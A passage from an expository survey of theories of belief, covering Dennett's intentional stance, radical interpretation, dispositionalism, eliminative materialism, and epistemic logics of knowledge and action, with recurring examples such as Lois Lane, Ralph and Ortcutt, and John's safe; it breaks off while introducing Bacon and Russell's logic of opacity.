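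An experiment by Kurdi and Dunham (2021) comes closer to ordinary belief. They told people that if a purple pentagon appeared, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was malicious, and if a green circle appeared, that he was trustworthy. Some people then saw one of the shapes, while others saw neither. Kurdi and Dunham measured people's automatic reactions to Ibbonif with a timed sorting task. The reactions followed whichever condition had been met, and people who saw no shape formed no attitude. If such reactions were only associations, the good word and the bad word should have cancelled out. A bare association between a name and a word can't explain the result because it can't represent a condition.

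In the same set of commentaries, Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery make the more general criticism that finding a few of the six features does not show that a representation is language-like, since Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that other formats share some of them. At most four of the six turned up together in any one case, and some artificial neural networks also have several. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that a critic should name a rival format and show that it explains the same data. This is fair for each particular experiment, but it does not make the language of thought more likely where nobody has yet worked out a rival.

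Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also say in their reply that some of the strongest support for the theory still comes from its usefulness in explaining belief, including why someone can believe a thing under one description and not under another. None of the experiments described here put anyone in Lois's position of having two names for one person without knowing that both refer to him. A pair of files would explain her behaviour at least as simply as a pair of sentences, so the logical reasoning in cases like Ibbonif's favours sentences more than opacity does.

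## The view that attitudes are patterns in behaviour, and the view that there are none

Dennett's chess program predictably brought its queen out early, though it stored no sentence about doing so. Dennett thought human beliefs might be similar. On his view, a report of what someone believes is true because of a pattern in what that person does, whatever is in their head. This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best made sense of by attributing them. *Eliminativists* also doubt that there are sentence-like beliefs in the brain, but they conclude that there may be no beliefs at all.

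### Dennett's procedure

To predict when an alarm clock will ring, one could calculate the movements of its parts from the laws of physics. It is easier to assume that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described a third method, which he called the *intentional stance*:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
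3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett's rule is to attribute belief in every truth that is relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, few people will believe him if he says he didn't know it was loaded. But he probably doesn't know how many people in the room were wearing glasses, because he had no interest in that. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar and that the stool is a yard away. For the third step, one starts with desires for things such as food, comfort and survival, and adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will help it get them.

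The method is a powerful way to predict behaviour. Suppose a woman on the phone repeats her husband's news that he will soon be home with his boss, and asks him to buy wine for dinner. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. Dennett imagined a Martian who makes the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle, including those in another car, five miles away, that the driver will brake to avoid. He thought that if the Martian did not also see people as having beliefs and desires, it would miss something real. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will react in the same way to all of them.

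The procedure may seem too easy to apply, since one could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that we already knew it would not move, so the attribution does not help us predict its behaviour. He was willing to grant a thermostat a few very simple beliefs, though it is hard to say what they are about, since the same device could control the level of water in a tank. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it could do fewer other jobs unchanged with each addition, and its beliefs would be more definitely about heat. Dennett saw only a difference of degree between the thermostat and a person.

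In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a grid of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Similarly, "She will duck because she sees the brick coming" replaces an impossibly long account of light, nerves and muscles.

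Dennett also held that such patterns have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more of the people who see it will come to believe that there is a free lunch. The colour of the letters matters much less. He thought that anyone who finds such a difference, and can test it by changing the sign, has found a cause.

### Interpreting a stranger from nothing

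Davidson reached a similar view by asking how someone could come to understand a speaker of an unknown language, a task he called *radical interpretation*. Suppose the speaker says "Es regnet" when it is raining. The interpreter can tell that the speaker takes the sentence to be true, but the speaker does so partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. The interpreter could work out the meaning from the belief, or the belief from the meaning, but starts with neither. Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory of the speaker must therefore supply meanings and beliefs together.

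Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which tells the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible. A reasonable person standing in the rain would believe that it is raining, so the interpreter attributes this belief to the speaker and guesses that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. She then tests the guess on other days and against other sentences that contain "regnet". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that charity requires her to attribute a mistake when doing so makes better sense of what the speaker does. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, stress that the principle is not optional. Davidson held that a state is a belief only if it belongs to a system of attitudes that is on the whole reasonable.

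Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more to go on. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how his internal states cause one another, and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour and its circumstances. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that programmes restricted to behaviour have gradually lost favour to ones like Lewis's. Lewis was not offering a practical method, because nobody could know so much about Karl. He wanted to know how the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind, and he proposed six constraints:

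- *Charity*: Karl believes roughly what we would believe if we had had his evidence and training, and the same goes for his desires.
- *Rationalisation*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move his body as he does.
- *Truthfulness*: if a sentence of his means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless there is a lion, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
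- *Manifestation*: what he is inclined to say normally reveals what he believes.
- *The triangle*: he has the same beliefs and desires whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before the meanings of his words, counting his speech as one more kind of behaviour. He thought Davidson had relied too heavily on language. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by considering only the facts about Karl and not those about others of his kind.

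### Belief as a tendency to act

Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and best developed one he knows for explaining what attitudes are about by facts internal to the thinker. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker had offered a different account in *Inquiry* (1984), which defines belief and desire together:

- A person desires that *p* if they tend to act in ways that would bring *p* about, supposing their beliefs are true.
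- A person believes that *p* if they tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires, supposing that *p* and their other beliefs are true.

These definitions alone don't settle what a person believes and wants. A man who walks to the fridge may want a drink and believe there is one inside, or want to stay thirsty and believe the fridge is empty. Almost any act will fit any desire if we allow strange enough beliefs. Stalnaker therefore added that a belief is a state people are normally in *because* things are as they believe them to be. The man has probably seen a drink in the fridge, which is a good reason to prefer the first explanation.

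Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief, published in 2002, covers thoughts and feelings as well as actions. Each belief has a stereotype, a set of things that people expect of someone who holds it. A woman who believes there is juice in the fridge is expected to go there when thirsty, say so if asked, leave juice off the shopping list and feel surprised if it has gone. She has the belief if she fits the stereotype closely enough, and no single item is essential. This is a form of *dispositionalism*, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways.

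Schwitzgebel's account suits cases where it is hard to say whether someone has a belief. A man slowly forgetting a college acquaintance's surname may at first recall it immediately, later recall it only on some days, and finally not recognise it. It seems pointless to ask on which day he stopped believing that this was the name. A defender of inner sentences could say that the sentence is still stored but has become hard to retrieve. That might be how forgetting works, but we would still not know whether he believes it.

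### Lois without inner names

When Clark rang Lois, an interpreter who said she already believed that Superman was at the school board meeting would have wrongly predicted that she would rush out. Dennett's rule gives a better result. It matters greatly to Lois that Clark is Superman, but because of his disguise, her experience has not revealed this to her, so we should attribute to her the false belief that they are two men.

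Dennett still needs to say which propositions appear in this interpretation. If they contain Superman himself, as Russellians think, then Jimmy's news doesn't change which proposition Lois believes about Superman's location. In "Beyond Belief" (1982), Dennett proposed describing a person's *notional world*, roughly the world that person is best fitted to act in. Lois's notional world contains two men, only one of whom can fly.

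Davidson's interpreter can use what Lois says. She accepts "Superman can fly" and rejects "Clark Kent can fly", and it is more charitable to think that she has mistaken one man for two than that she knowingly contradicts herself. Davidson also had a theory of reports, which he first gave in 1968 for "said that". On this theory, "Lois believes that Clark can fly" amounts to two sentences, "Lois believes that" and "Clark can fly", where "that" refers to the speaker's utterance of the second. If the speaker replaces "Clark" with "Superman", "that" refers to a different utterance, so one report may be true and the other false even though both names refer to the same man.

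But Frege cases also seem to occur in creatures without language. A dog may bark at its owner when he comes in wearing a mask, then greet him when he takes it off. Dennett and Lewis can explain the barking by saying that the dog believes he is a stranger, but Davidson could not, because he held that creatures without language have no beliefs.

Lewis has more difficulty with Kripke's Pierre. "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" appear to be true in exactly the same circumstances. By the triangle principle, Pierre should then believe both to the same degree, but he accepts one and rejects the other. Lewis had required the principle's truth conditions to be of "a sufficiently rich sort", but did not say how rich. In a 1981 paper on Pierre, he argued that the possible worlds that fit Pierre's beliefs contain two cities, a pretty one he has heard about and an ugly one he lives in. Stalnaker,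 who also used possible worlds to describe what someone believes, could say that Lois's belief is partly about names, and is true in worlds where "Clark Kent" and "Superman" are the names of different men.

Schwitzgebel could say that Lois fits the stereotype for believing that Superman is strong but not the one for believing that Clark is. She would ask Superman to lift a fallen beam, but she would not ask Clark. This description is correct, but it does not explain why so many of her tendencies change at once when she learns who Clark is. Fodor could explain the change by saying that she gains one new mental sentence, "Clark is Superman".

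An interpretationist can accept that something in her brain explains the change but deny that her belief *is* that thing. Dennett expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, because a finite brain must have an economical way of representing so much. He objected only to treating this as obvious. Because people's behaviour shows the pattern, one can be sure of it without being sure what mechanism produces it.

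### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for anyone who defines the mind by behaviour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but it only looks up its replies, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If it also controlled a body this way, we could predict its behaviour very successfully from the intentional stance, so by Dennett's definition it would be a believer.

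Nobody could build such a machine. If a conversation has a hundred turns and each could sensibly go in ten ways, the list needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett argued similarly about brains that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply the complexity of its design, so anything that behaves as flexibly as a person must use a much cleverer method than consulting a list. He concluded that his test is harder to pass than it appears, because it severely limits what a believer can be like inside.

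That is a good reason to trust the test in practice. But Dennett claimed that being predictable in this way is *all there is* to being a believer, and Block can refute that with an exception that is merely imaginable. Lewis has a better reply to Block, because the facts he allows include how Karl's inner states cause one another. He can require a believer to have states that combine to produce actions, which the entries in a list do not do. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include feelings, so he can exclude the machine if it feels no surprise when what it has said turns out to be wrong.

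### When two interpretations fit

Several interpretations might account for a person's behaviour equally well. Davidson accepted this for the reference of words. One interpreter may take "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Another may take "Rome" to refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome, and the predicate to apply to areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. Both interpreters are then right about when "Rome is a city in Italy" is true. Davidson thought this was as harmless as being able to measure the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

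Dennett thought the comparison understated the problem, because the two scales never lead to different predictions. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella. They agree about most things, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Each is sometimes wrong and treats the errors as noise, and over the years neither predicts better than the other. Dennett held that both patterns are real, and that even if Brown turns out to be right about the suicide, there may be no further fact that makes his account of Ella's beliefs the true one.

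This is hard to accept about a desire to die. One could look for evidence in what Ella would have done in other circumstances, but Dennett's example assumes that the two accounts do equally well overall. Lewis was less willing to give up the idea that there is a single answer. He allowed that a compulsive thief may have desires so confused that no interpretation fits perfectly and several imperfect ones are equally good. But if anyone proved that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly, he would conclude that we had not found all the constraints on interpretation. He called this a "credo" and gave no argument for it.

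The same issue arises with the poisoner who has two motives. If both accounts of her motive fit everything she did and would have done, Dennett can say that there is no fact about which desire she acted on. Davidson cannot say this so easily, because he held that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act.

### Churchland's case against beliefs

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, which he called *folk psychology*. Its laws are so familiar that people seldom state them. For example:

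- If someone fears that *p*, they desire that not-*p*.
- If someone hopes that *p* and discovers that *p*, they are pleased that *p*.

Churchland compared the laws of folk psychology with the physical law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. The physical law uses relations between numbers, and the psychological laws use relations between propositions. But if folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, like the theory that the heavens turn round the earth each day.

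Churchland thought folk psychology was doing badly. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. It does no better with how infants learn, since storing and using propositional attitudes is a skill they would have to acquire. People also apply folk psychology to fewer things than they once did, when they explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. Churchland added that we are hardly better at explaining human behaviour with it than Sophocles was more than two thousand years ago. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience have grown into one connected account of the human body, in which beliefs and desires have no place.

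One defence of folk psychology is that beliefs are abstract states, which different physical systems could share, so neuroscience could not replace them. Churchland replied that an alchemist could have defended the theory of spirits in the same way. Alchemists said that mercury's spirit made metals shine and melt. When chemistry arrived, they could have redefined "having the spirit of mercury" as the tendency to shine, melt and combine with certain other things, and said that chemistry described a different level of reality. Churchland thought the defence could not show that folk psychology is a good theory, because it would also have saved alchemy.

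He claimed only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, not that he had proved there are no beliefs. In one of his speculations, a brain state is like a solid in four or five dimensions, and the sentence someone utters is its one-dimensional shadow. On such a theory, Lois's case would raise no puzzle about which proposition she believes, but neuroscientists would still have to explain why she sits still after one phone call and rushes out after hearing from Jimmy.

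Churchland's list of failures is less damaging than it looks. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that one theory need not explain everything about the mind. A good explanation of why Oedipus left Corinth does not also have to explain sleep. The lack of connection with neuroscience matters more, but perhaps nobody has found the connection yet.

### Stich on similarity

Stich's argument in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) is about how we decide what someone believes. On his analysis, to say that Lois believes that Superman can fly is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "Superman can fly". States can be similar in their effects on thought and action, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they are about. Two states can be similar in one of these respects but not in another, and speakers give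 the respects different weight on different occasions.

Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, an old woman who had been shocked as a girl by the assassination of President McKinley. As her memory failed, she could still answer "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to him, but she could no longer say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It seems wrong to say that she still believed he had been assassinated, although there was no clear point at which she stopped believing it. Stich saw the same difficulty with small children and with people from very different cultures. We struggle to say what they believe because their other beliefs are so unlike ours, even if their minds work by the same laws. He concluded that scientists should not state those laws in terms of belief.

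This is a good argument against using ordinary belief reports unchanged in a science, but it does not show that the reports are false. "Tall" is vague and its standard shifts with the conversation, but some people are tall. Schwitzgebel could say that Mrs T came to fit less and less of the stereotype, which seems a fair description of her. Frege cases also fit Stich's analysis, since Lois's two states are similar in what they are about but not in their effects, and a speaker can care about either. Stich later gave up the eliminativist conclusion. He came to think that beliefs may exist even if folk psychology is badly wrong about them, just as stars exist even though early astronomers were wrong about them.

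### Prediction, and the charge of self-defeat

Folk psychology's great advantage is that people can use it to predict one another remarkably well. Churchland granted this, but pointed out that alchemists also had some practical control over metals. Dennett answered that a replacement would have to be usable as well as more accurate. A complete description of the brain would predict things that Brown and Jones dismiss as noise, but it would be about as cumbersome as a list of every dot in the grid. He thought a better general method of prediction was possible, but offered to bet against it. His reply is persuasive that people will keep using folk psychology. But a rough theory can be useful and still false, so his reply settles the existence of beliefs only for someone who already agrees that a sufficiently useful pattern is enough for a belief.

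A different reply is that nobody can coherently deny that there are beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, C. D. Broad argued similarly in 1925 that the view that there are no mental states seems to require that people misjudge, and a misjudgement is a mental state. In the version Churchland discussed, a statement is only noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism were true, stating it would express neither, so the statement would be meaningless and could not be true.

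Churchland answered with an analogy he credited to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. They could have argued that anyone who denied this refuted himself, since a speaker without vital spirit would be dead and his words mere noise. The argument fails because it assumes the theory of life that the speaker rejects. In the same way, the charge against eliminativism assumes that words get their meaning from beliefs and intentions, which an eliminativist will deny.

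The analogy answers the charge of contradiction. But biologists could eventually explain what it is to be alive without appealing to vital spirit, whereas Churchland had no comparable account of what it is to assert something, or to be wrong about it, without believing anything.

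## Logics of belief and knowledge for agents that act

A logic of belief is a set of rules for drawing conclusions about what someone believes. Logicians can write one without settling whether beliefs are inner sentences or patterns in behaviour, but they have to deal with opacity. Lois believes that Superman can fly, and because Superman is Clark Kent, the ordinary rule for identity would let us infer that she believes Clark Kent can fly. Designers of planning programs have the same problem, since a program that works with other agents must predict what they will do from what they believe and want.

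### Someone Ralph believes to be a spy

Quine showed in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) that the trouble extends from names to the word "someone". If Witold wishes for a president, he may have a candidate in mind, or he may only want his country to have a president. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" is ambiguous in the same way (∃*x* means "there is an *x* such that"):

- *Notional*: Ralph believes that ∃*x* (*x* is a spy).
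- *Relational*: ∃*x* (Ralph believes that *x* is a spy).

Nearly everyone believes that there are spies, but only a person with a suspect has the relational belief.

Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and believes this man is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing once at the beach, and believes this man is not a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy seems to depend on how we describe Ortcutt, but the *x* in the relational formula stands for the man himself, however we describe him. Quine concluded that the formula makes no sense as it stands. *Puzzles of Existential Generalisation from Type-theoretic Perspective* (2022) likewise treats substitution as the real issue.

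Quine still wanted to distinguish Ralph from people who have no suspect. He proposed a second kind of belief, a relation between Ralph, Ortcutt and the property of being a spy. "Ralph believes *of Ortcutt* that he is a spy" is a *de re* report, so any other name for Ortcutt can replace "Ortcutt" in it. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, but it doesn't follow that Ralph believes anyone to be both a spy and not a spy. Quine allowed an inference called *exportation*, from "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" to "Ralph believes of the man in the brown hat that he is a spy".

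But exportation makes it too easy to infer that someone suspects a particular person. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two are the same height. He will conclude that the shortest spy is a spy. Exportation then implies that there is someone Ralph believes to be a spy, namely the shortest spy, whoever that is.

Kaplan answered Quine in "Quantifying In" (1969), using only ordinary belief and a condition on names:

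- Ralph believes *x* to be a spy if and only if there is a name α such that α represents *x* to Ralph, and Ralph believes "α is a spy".

"Names" here include descriptions and mental images. A name represents *x* to Ralph if it refers to *x*, *x* played a suitable part in causing Ralph to have it, and it is vivid enough to matter in how he thinks about the world. "The man in the brown hat" meets these conditions, but "the shortest spy" does not, because no particular spy caused Ralph to think of it. Ralph thus believes Ortcutt to be a spy under one name and believes him not to be one under another. This is consistent, and it makes the relational formula meaningful again. The vividness condition is the weak point, because a detective may form a vivid picture of a murderer from clues the murderer left and still say that there is nobody he suspects.

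### Belief as truth in every compatible world

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, name *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, as the first book on the logic of knowledge. Hintikka's idea was that someone's beliefs rule out some possible worlds and leave others open:

- "*A* believes that *p*" is true in a world *w* if and only if *p* is true in every world compatible with what *A* believes in *w*.

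The clause for knowledge is the same, except that *w* itself must be one of the compatible worlds, because nobody can know something false.

Suppose that in every world compatible with Lois's beliefs, "Superman" picks out a man who can fly and "Clark Kent" picks out a different man who can't. By the clause, she believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can. We can safely swap the names after "Lois believes that" only if they pick out the same man in all of those worlds. The truth of "Superman is Clark Kent" guarantees this just for the actual world. If Lois learns who Clark is, worlds where the names pick out different men are no longer compatible with her beliefs, and we can swap the names safely.

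This explanation requires names that can pick out different people in different worlds. On Kripke's view they can't, so the substitution goes through. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) points out that ordinary modal logics are often not opaque for identity. One can reply that Hintikka's worlds represent what is possible for all Lois believes, not what could really have happened, so Kripke's view of "could have" need not apply to them. But the rules for names whose reference varies are hard to get right. *Semantic Incompleteness of Liberman et al. (2020)'s Hilbert-style System for Term-modal Logic* (2025) proves that some formulas that are always true can't be derived from one recent set of axioms for a logic with identity and such names.

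Hintikka's approach also explains why Ralph doesn't have a suspect just because he believes the shortest spy is a spy. To have a suspect, the same person must be a spy in every world compatible with his beliefs, and the shortest spy is a different person in different worlds. But if the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach are both Ortcutt in all of Ralph's worlds, then Ortcutt both is and is not a spy in those worlds, which is impossible. One solution is to let two people in Ralph's worlds correspond to the actual Ortcutt, much as Lewis put two cities in the worlds that fit Pierre's beliefs.

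### Logical omniscience

Suppose that Ann believes several propositions, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, which together entail *q*. Hintikka's clause then implies that she believes *q*:

1. Take any world compatible with what Ann believes. By the clause, *p*₁ to *pₙ* are all true in it.
2. They entail *q*, so *q* is true in every world where they are all true, including this one.
3. So *q* is true in every world compatible with what Ann believes, and by the clause she believes *q*.

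This result is called *logical omniscience*. If Ann knows the rules of chess, she also knows whether White can force a win, since the rules settle it. She believes every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all worlds. If her beliefs contradict one another, no world is compatible with them, so every proposition is trivially true in all such worlds, and she believes everything. The clause is also not *hyperintensional*, which means that if two propositions are true in exactly the same possible worlds, anyone who believes one counts as believing the other.

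For some purposes omniscience does no harm. Fagin and colleagues find it useful to attribute knowledge even to the wires in a computer system. A wire does no reasoning, so it can "know" a fact only in the sense that the fact holds in every state of the system compatible with the wire's own state. But omniscience is a serious fault in a logic for explaining what people do, since people often act as they do only because they haven't worked something out.

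### Concepts of telephone numbers

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted programs to reason about who knows what. For example, a program that has to telephone Mike must find someone who knows his number. *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (McCarthy 1979) keeps ordinary logic, including the rule for identity, and adds *concepts*, which correspond to Frege's senses, to the things it describes. Capitalized terms stand for concepts, and the same terms in lowercase stand for the things themselves. So *mike* stands for Mike, *Mike* for the concept of him, *telephone mike* for his number and *Telephone Mike* for a concept of that number.

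Suppose that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Mary has the same number as Mike:

- true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)
- true Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike)

From these it does not follow that Pat knows Mary's number:

- true Know(Pat, Telephone Mary)

McCarthy used a function *denot* that takes a concept to the thing it is a concept of. The statement about Mary and Mike amounts to this:

- denot Telephone Mary = denot Telephone Mike

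The two concepts differ even though the numbers are identical, so the rule for identity doesn't let us swap one concept for the other. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, we would also need suitable axioms about knowledge and the premise that Pat knows the numbers are the same, which McCarthy wrote as "true K(Pat, Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike))". By contrast, "dialled" is transparent, so if Pat dialled Mike's number, he dialled Mary's.

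McCarthy treated Ralph in the same way, with two concepts P1 and P2:

- true Believe(Ralph, Isspy P1)
- true Believe(Ralph, Not Isspy P2)
- denot P1 = ortcutt and denot P2 = ortcutt

Further sentences would describe how Ralph formed each concept. If he formed P1 when he saw the man in the brown hat and P2 when he saw the man at the beach, a program can predict that he will report the man he sees lurking in a hat but not the one he sees sunbathing. McCarthy admitted this was a rather weak analysis of what "Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy" means, but he thought it an adequate notation for drawing correct conclusions about what Ralph will do.

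In another example, Pat knows Mike's number and wants Joe to know it. A proof of about fifteen steps from McCarthy's axioms shows that Joe will know it. The proof goes from what Pat knows and wants to what he tells Joe, with no separate step in which Pat forms an intention.

McCarthy left open what concepts are and when two concepts are the same. If "not not *Q*" is the same concept as *Q*, then anyone who believes *Q* also believes "not not *Q*". The more logically equivalent concepts we count as identical, the closer we come to treating agents as logically omniscient.

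### What one must know to open a safe

Any adult with normal hands can turn a dial to 11L-22R-33L. If that is a safe's combination, everyone is physically able to do something that would open it. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) complained that planning programs typically concluded from such facts that the agent could open the safe. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had tried to avoid this with a special term for a person's "idea of the combination". But if their logic had let this term depend on the combination itself, then whenever two safes had the same combination, each person would have had to have the same idea of both combinations.

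Moore started from a general principle instead. To achieve a goal by an act, an agent must know *what act to perform*:

- *A* can bring about *p* if and only if there is an act *c* such that *A* knows that doing *c* would bring about *p*.

The place of "there is" makes the same difference here as it does with Ralph. John may know that the safe has some combination or other, or there may be a particular combination that he knows to be the right one. Moore used Hintikka's clause to reason about the difference. Suppose that there is a combination, 11L-22R-33L, that John knows to be the right one:

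1. By Hintikka's clause, 11L-22R-33L is the right combination in every world compatible with what John knows.
2. John is standing at the safe and knows it, so he is at the safe in all those worlds.
3. John knows that dialling the combination of a safe opens it. So in all those worlds, dialling 11L-22R-33L would open this one.
4. There is therefore an act that John knows would open the safe, and so he can open it.

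If John knows only that the safe has a combination, step 1 fails. The right combination is 11L-22R-33L in one of his worlds and something else in another, so no single sequence of turns opens the safe in all of them. Dialling the combination would open it in every world, but that means a different sequence of turns in each. John can therefore want the safe open, believe that dialling the combination would open it, and still be unable to act on this belief. Wanting *X* and believing that *A* will bring it about explains an action only if the agent thinks of *A* in a way that they can act on.

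An agent can also act to find something out. John may read the combination on a piece of paper and then open the safe. A litmus test is less direct, because the chemist looks at the colour of the paper to learn the acidity of the liquid. Moore wanted his program to infer that she learns the acidity from knowing that she has dipped the paper, what colour it is now, and how its colour depends on the acid. His method for automating such inferences translates statements about knowledge into statements about worlds in ordinary logic. But his agents are logically omniscient, so an agent with enough information to deduce the combination can always open the safe.

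*Epistemic Skills* (2025) develops the distinction between knowing that there is some *x* and there being an *x* of which one knows something. It connects the first with "knowing that" and the second with "knowing how". It also distinguishes the skills an agent has now from those that would give her the knowledge if she acquired them. For example, an apprentice locksmith doesn't know how to open a safe by touch, but there may be a skill she could learn that would give her this knowledge.

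### Beliefs as a list with rules

Konolige (1980), in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, accepted Moore's account of how knowledge and action interact but objected to the use of possible worlds. Real agents have limited resources for reasoning, and it is hard to represent those limits if belief is truth in every compatible world. Konolige represented an agent's beliefs as a basic list of sentences, together with everything the agent can derive from the list. For example, an agent that looks at some toy blocks might have this list:

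- ON(B, C)
- For all *x* and *y*, if ON(*x*, *y*) then not CLEAR(*y*)

It derives "not CLEAR(C)" from these, and then believes that too. On this account, believing a sentence means being able to prove it from the list, and knowledge is true belief.

Konolige's account blocks substitution in the same way as the language of thought does, since an agent can swap two names only if it can derive a sentence identifying them. But he denied that an agent has to store such sentences. He wanted a model of the agent's beliefs that would predict its behaviour reasonably well.

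For simplicity, his 1980 paper let agents derive every logical consequence of their lists, so they were still omniscient. His later book, *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986), let them derive only what their own inference rules yield. An agent whose only rule is to infer *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" will not infer "not *P*" from "not *Q*" and "if *P* then *Q*". This is a more realistic account of limited reasoning, but it requires finding out which rules the agent has. The model also leaves out the time reasoning takes, because an agent already believes everything its rules will ever yield unless one limits the number of steps.

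### Three ways to weaken omniscience

Other logicians kept possible worlds and changed Hintikka's clause. Fagin and Halpern introduced awareness in the 1980s, along with a version of fragmented belief.

| Repair | *A* believes *p* when ... | What still follows | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness sets | *p* is true in all of *A*'s worlds, and *A* is aware of *p* | Every consequence that *A* is aware of | Consequences *A* has never considered |
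| Impossible worlds | *p* is true in all of *A*'s worlds, some of which break the laws of logic | Nothing, unless one restricts the worlds | Any consequence, however simple |
| Fragmented belief | *p* is true in all the worlds of at least one of *A*'s separate sets of worlds | Every consequence of any single belief | "*p* and *q*" from believing *p* and believing *q* |

Awareness helps most with people who have never thought of a proposition, and less with the chess player, who is aware of the proposition that White can force a win but has not worked out whether it is true. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) improves on this with a logic in which someone can be aware of a proposition that follows from what they know and still not explicitly know it. But in this logic, an agent who is aware of every proposition still explicitly knows every consequence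 of what they know.

Models of fragmented belief fit people who hold inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. Lewis gave himself as an example in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway near it ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, but he used different ones on different occasions and never put them together. But each fragment is still logically omniscient, so on this model he would have known every logical truth.

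Impossible worlds are the most flexible of the three, since the worlds compatible with a chess player's beliefs can include one where the rules are the same but White's winning strategy fails. If we allow all such worlds, someone can believe "*p* and *q*" without believing *p*. Requiring every simple step of reasoning to hold in every world would rule this out, but it would also bring back omniscience, because a long proof is a series of simple steps.

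The three repairs also treat Lois differently if, as Kripke thought, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" pick out the same man in every possible world. Awareness does not help, because she has certainly considered whether Clark can fly. Fragments might explain why she believes that the man can fly when she thinks of him in his cape and that he can't when she thinks of him at his desk. But she also believes that Superman is stronger than Clark, and no possible world fits this belief, so it can't belong to any fragment. Impossible worlds can represent it, because Superman need not be Clark in an impossible world. But they can also represent almost any other combination of beliefs, including ones nobody has, which makes this success a little less impressive.

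### Logics that let substitution fail

All these proposals try to show that the ordinary rule for identity is correct and that the argument about Lois misuses it. A more radical response is that the rule is wrong. The usual example is the planet Venus, which the ancients called Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. Suppose that Asher does not know that they are one planet. Bacon and Russell (2017), in *The Logic of Opacity*, take these three statements at face value:

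- Hesperus is Phosphorus.
- Asher believes that Hesperus is bright.
- Asher does not believe that Phosphorus is bright.

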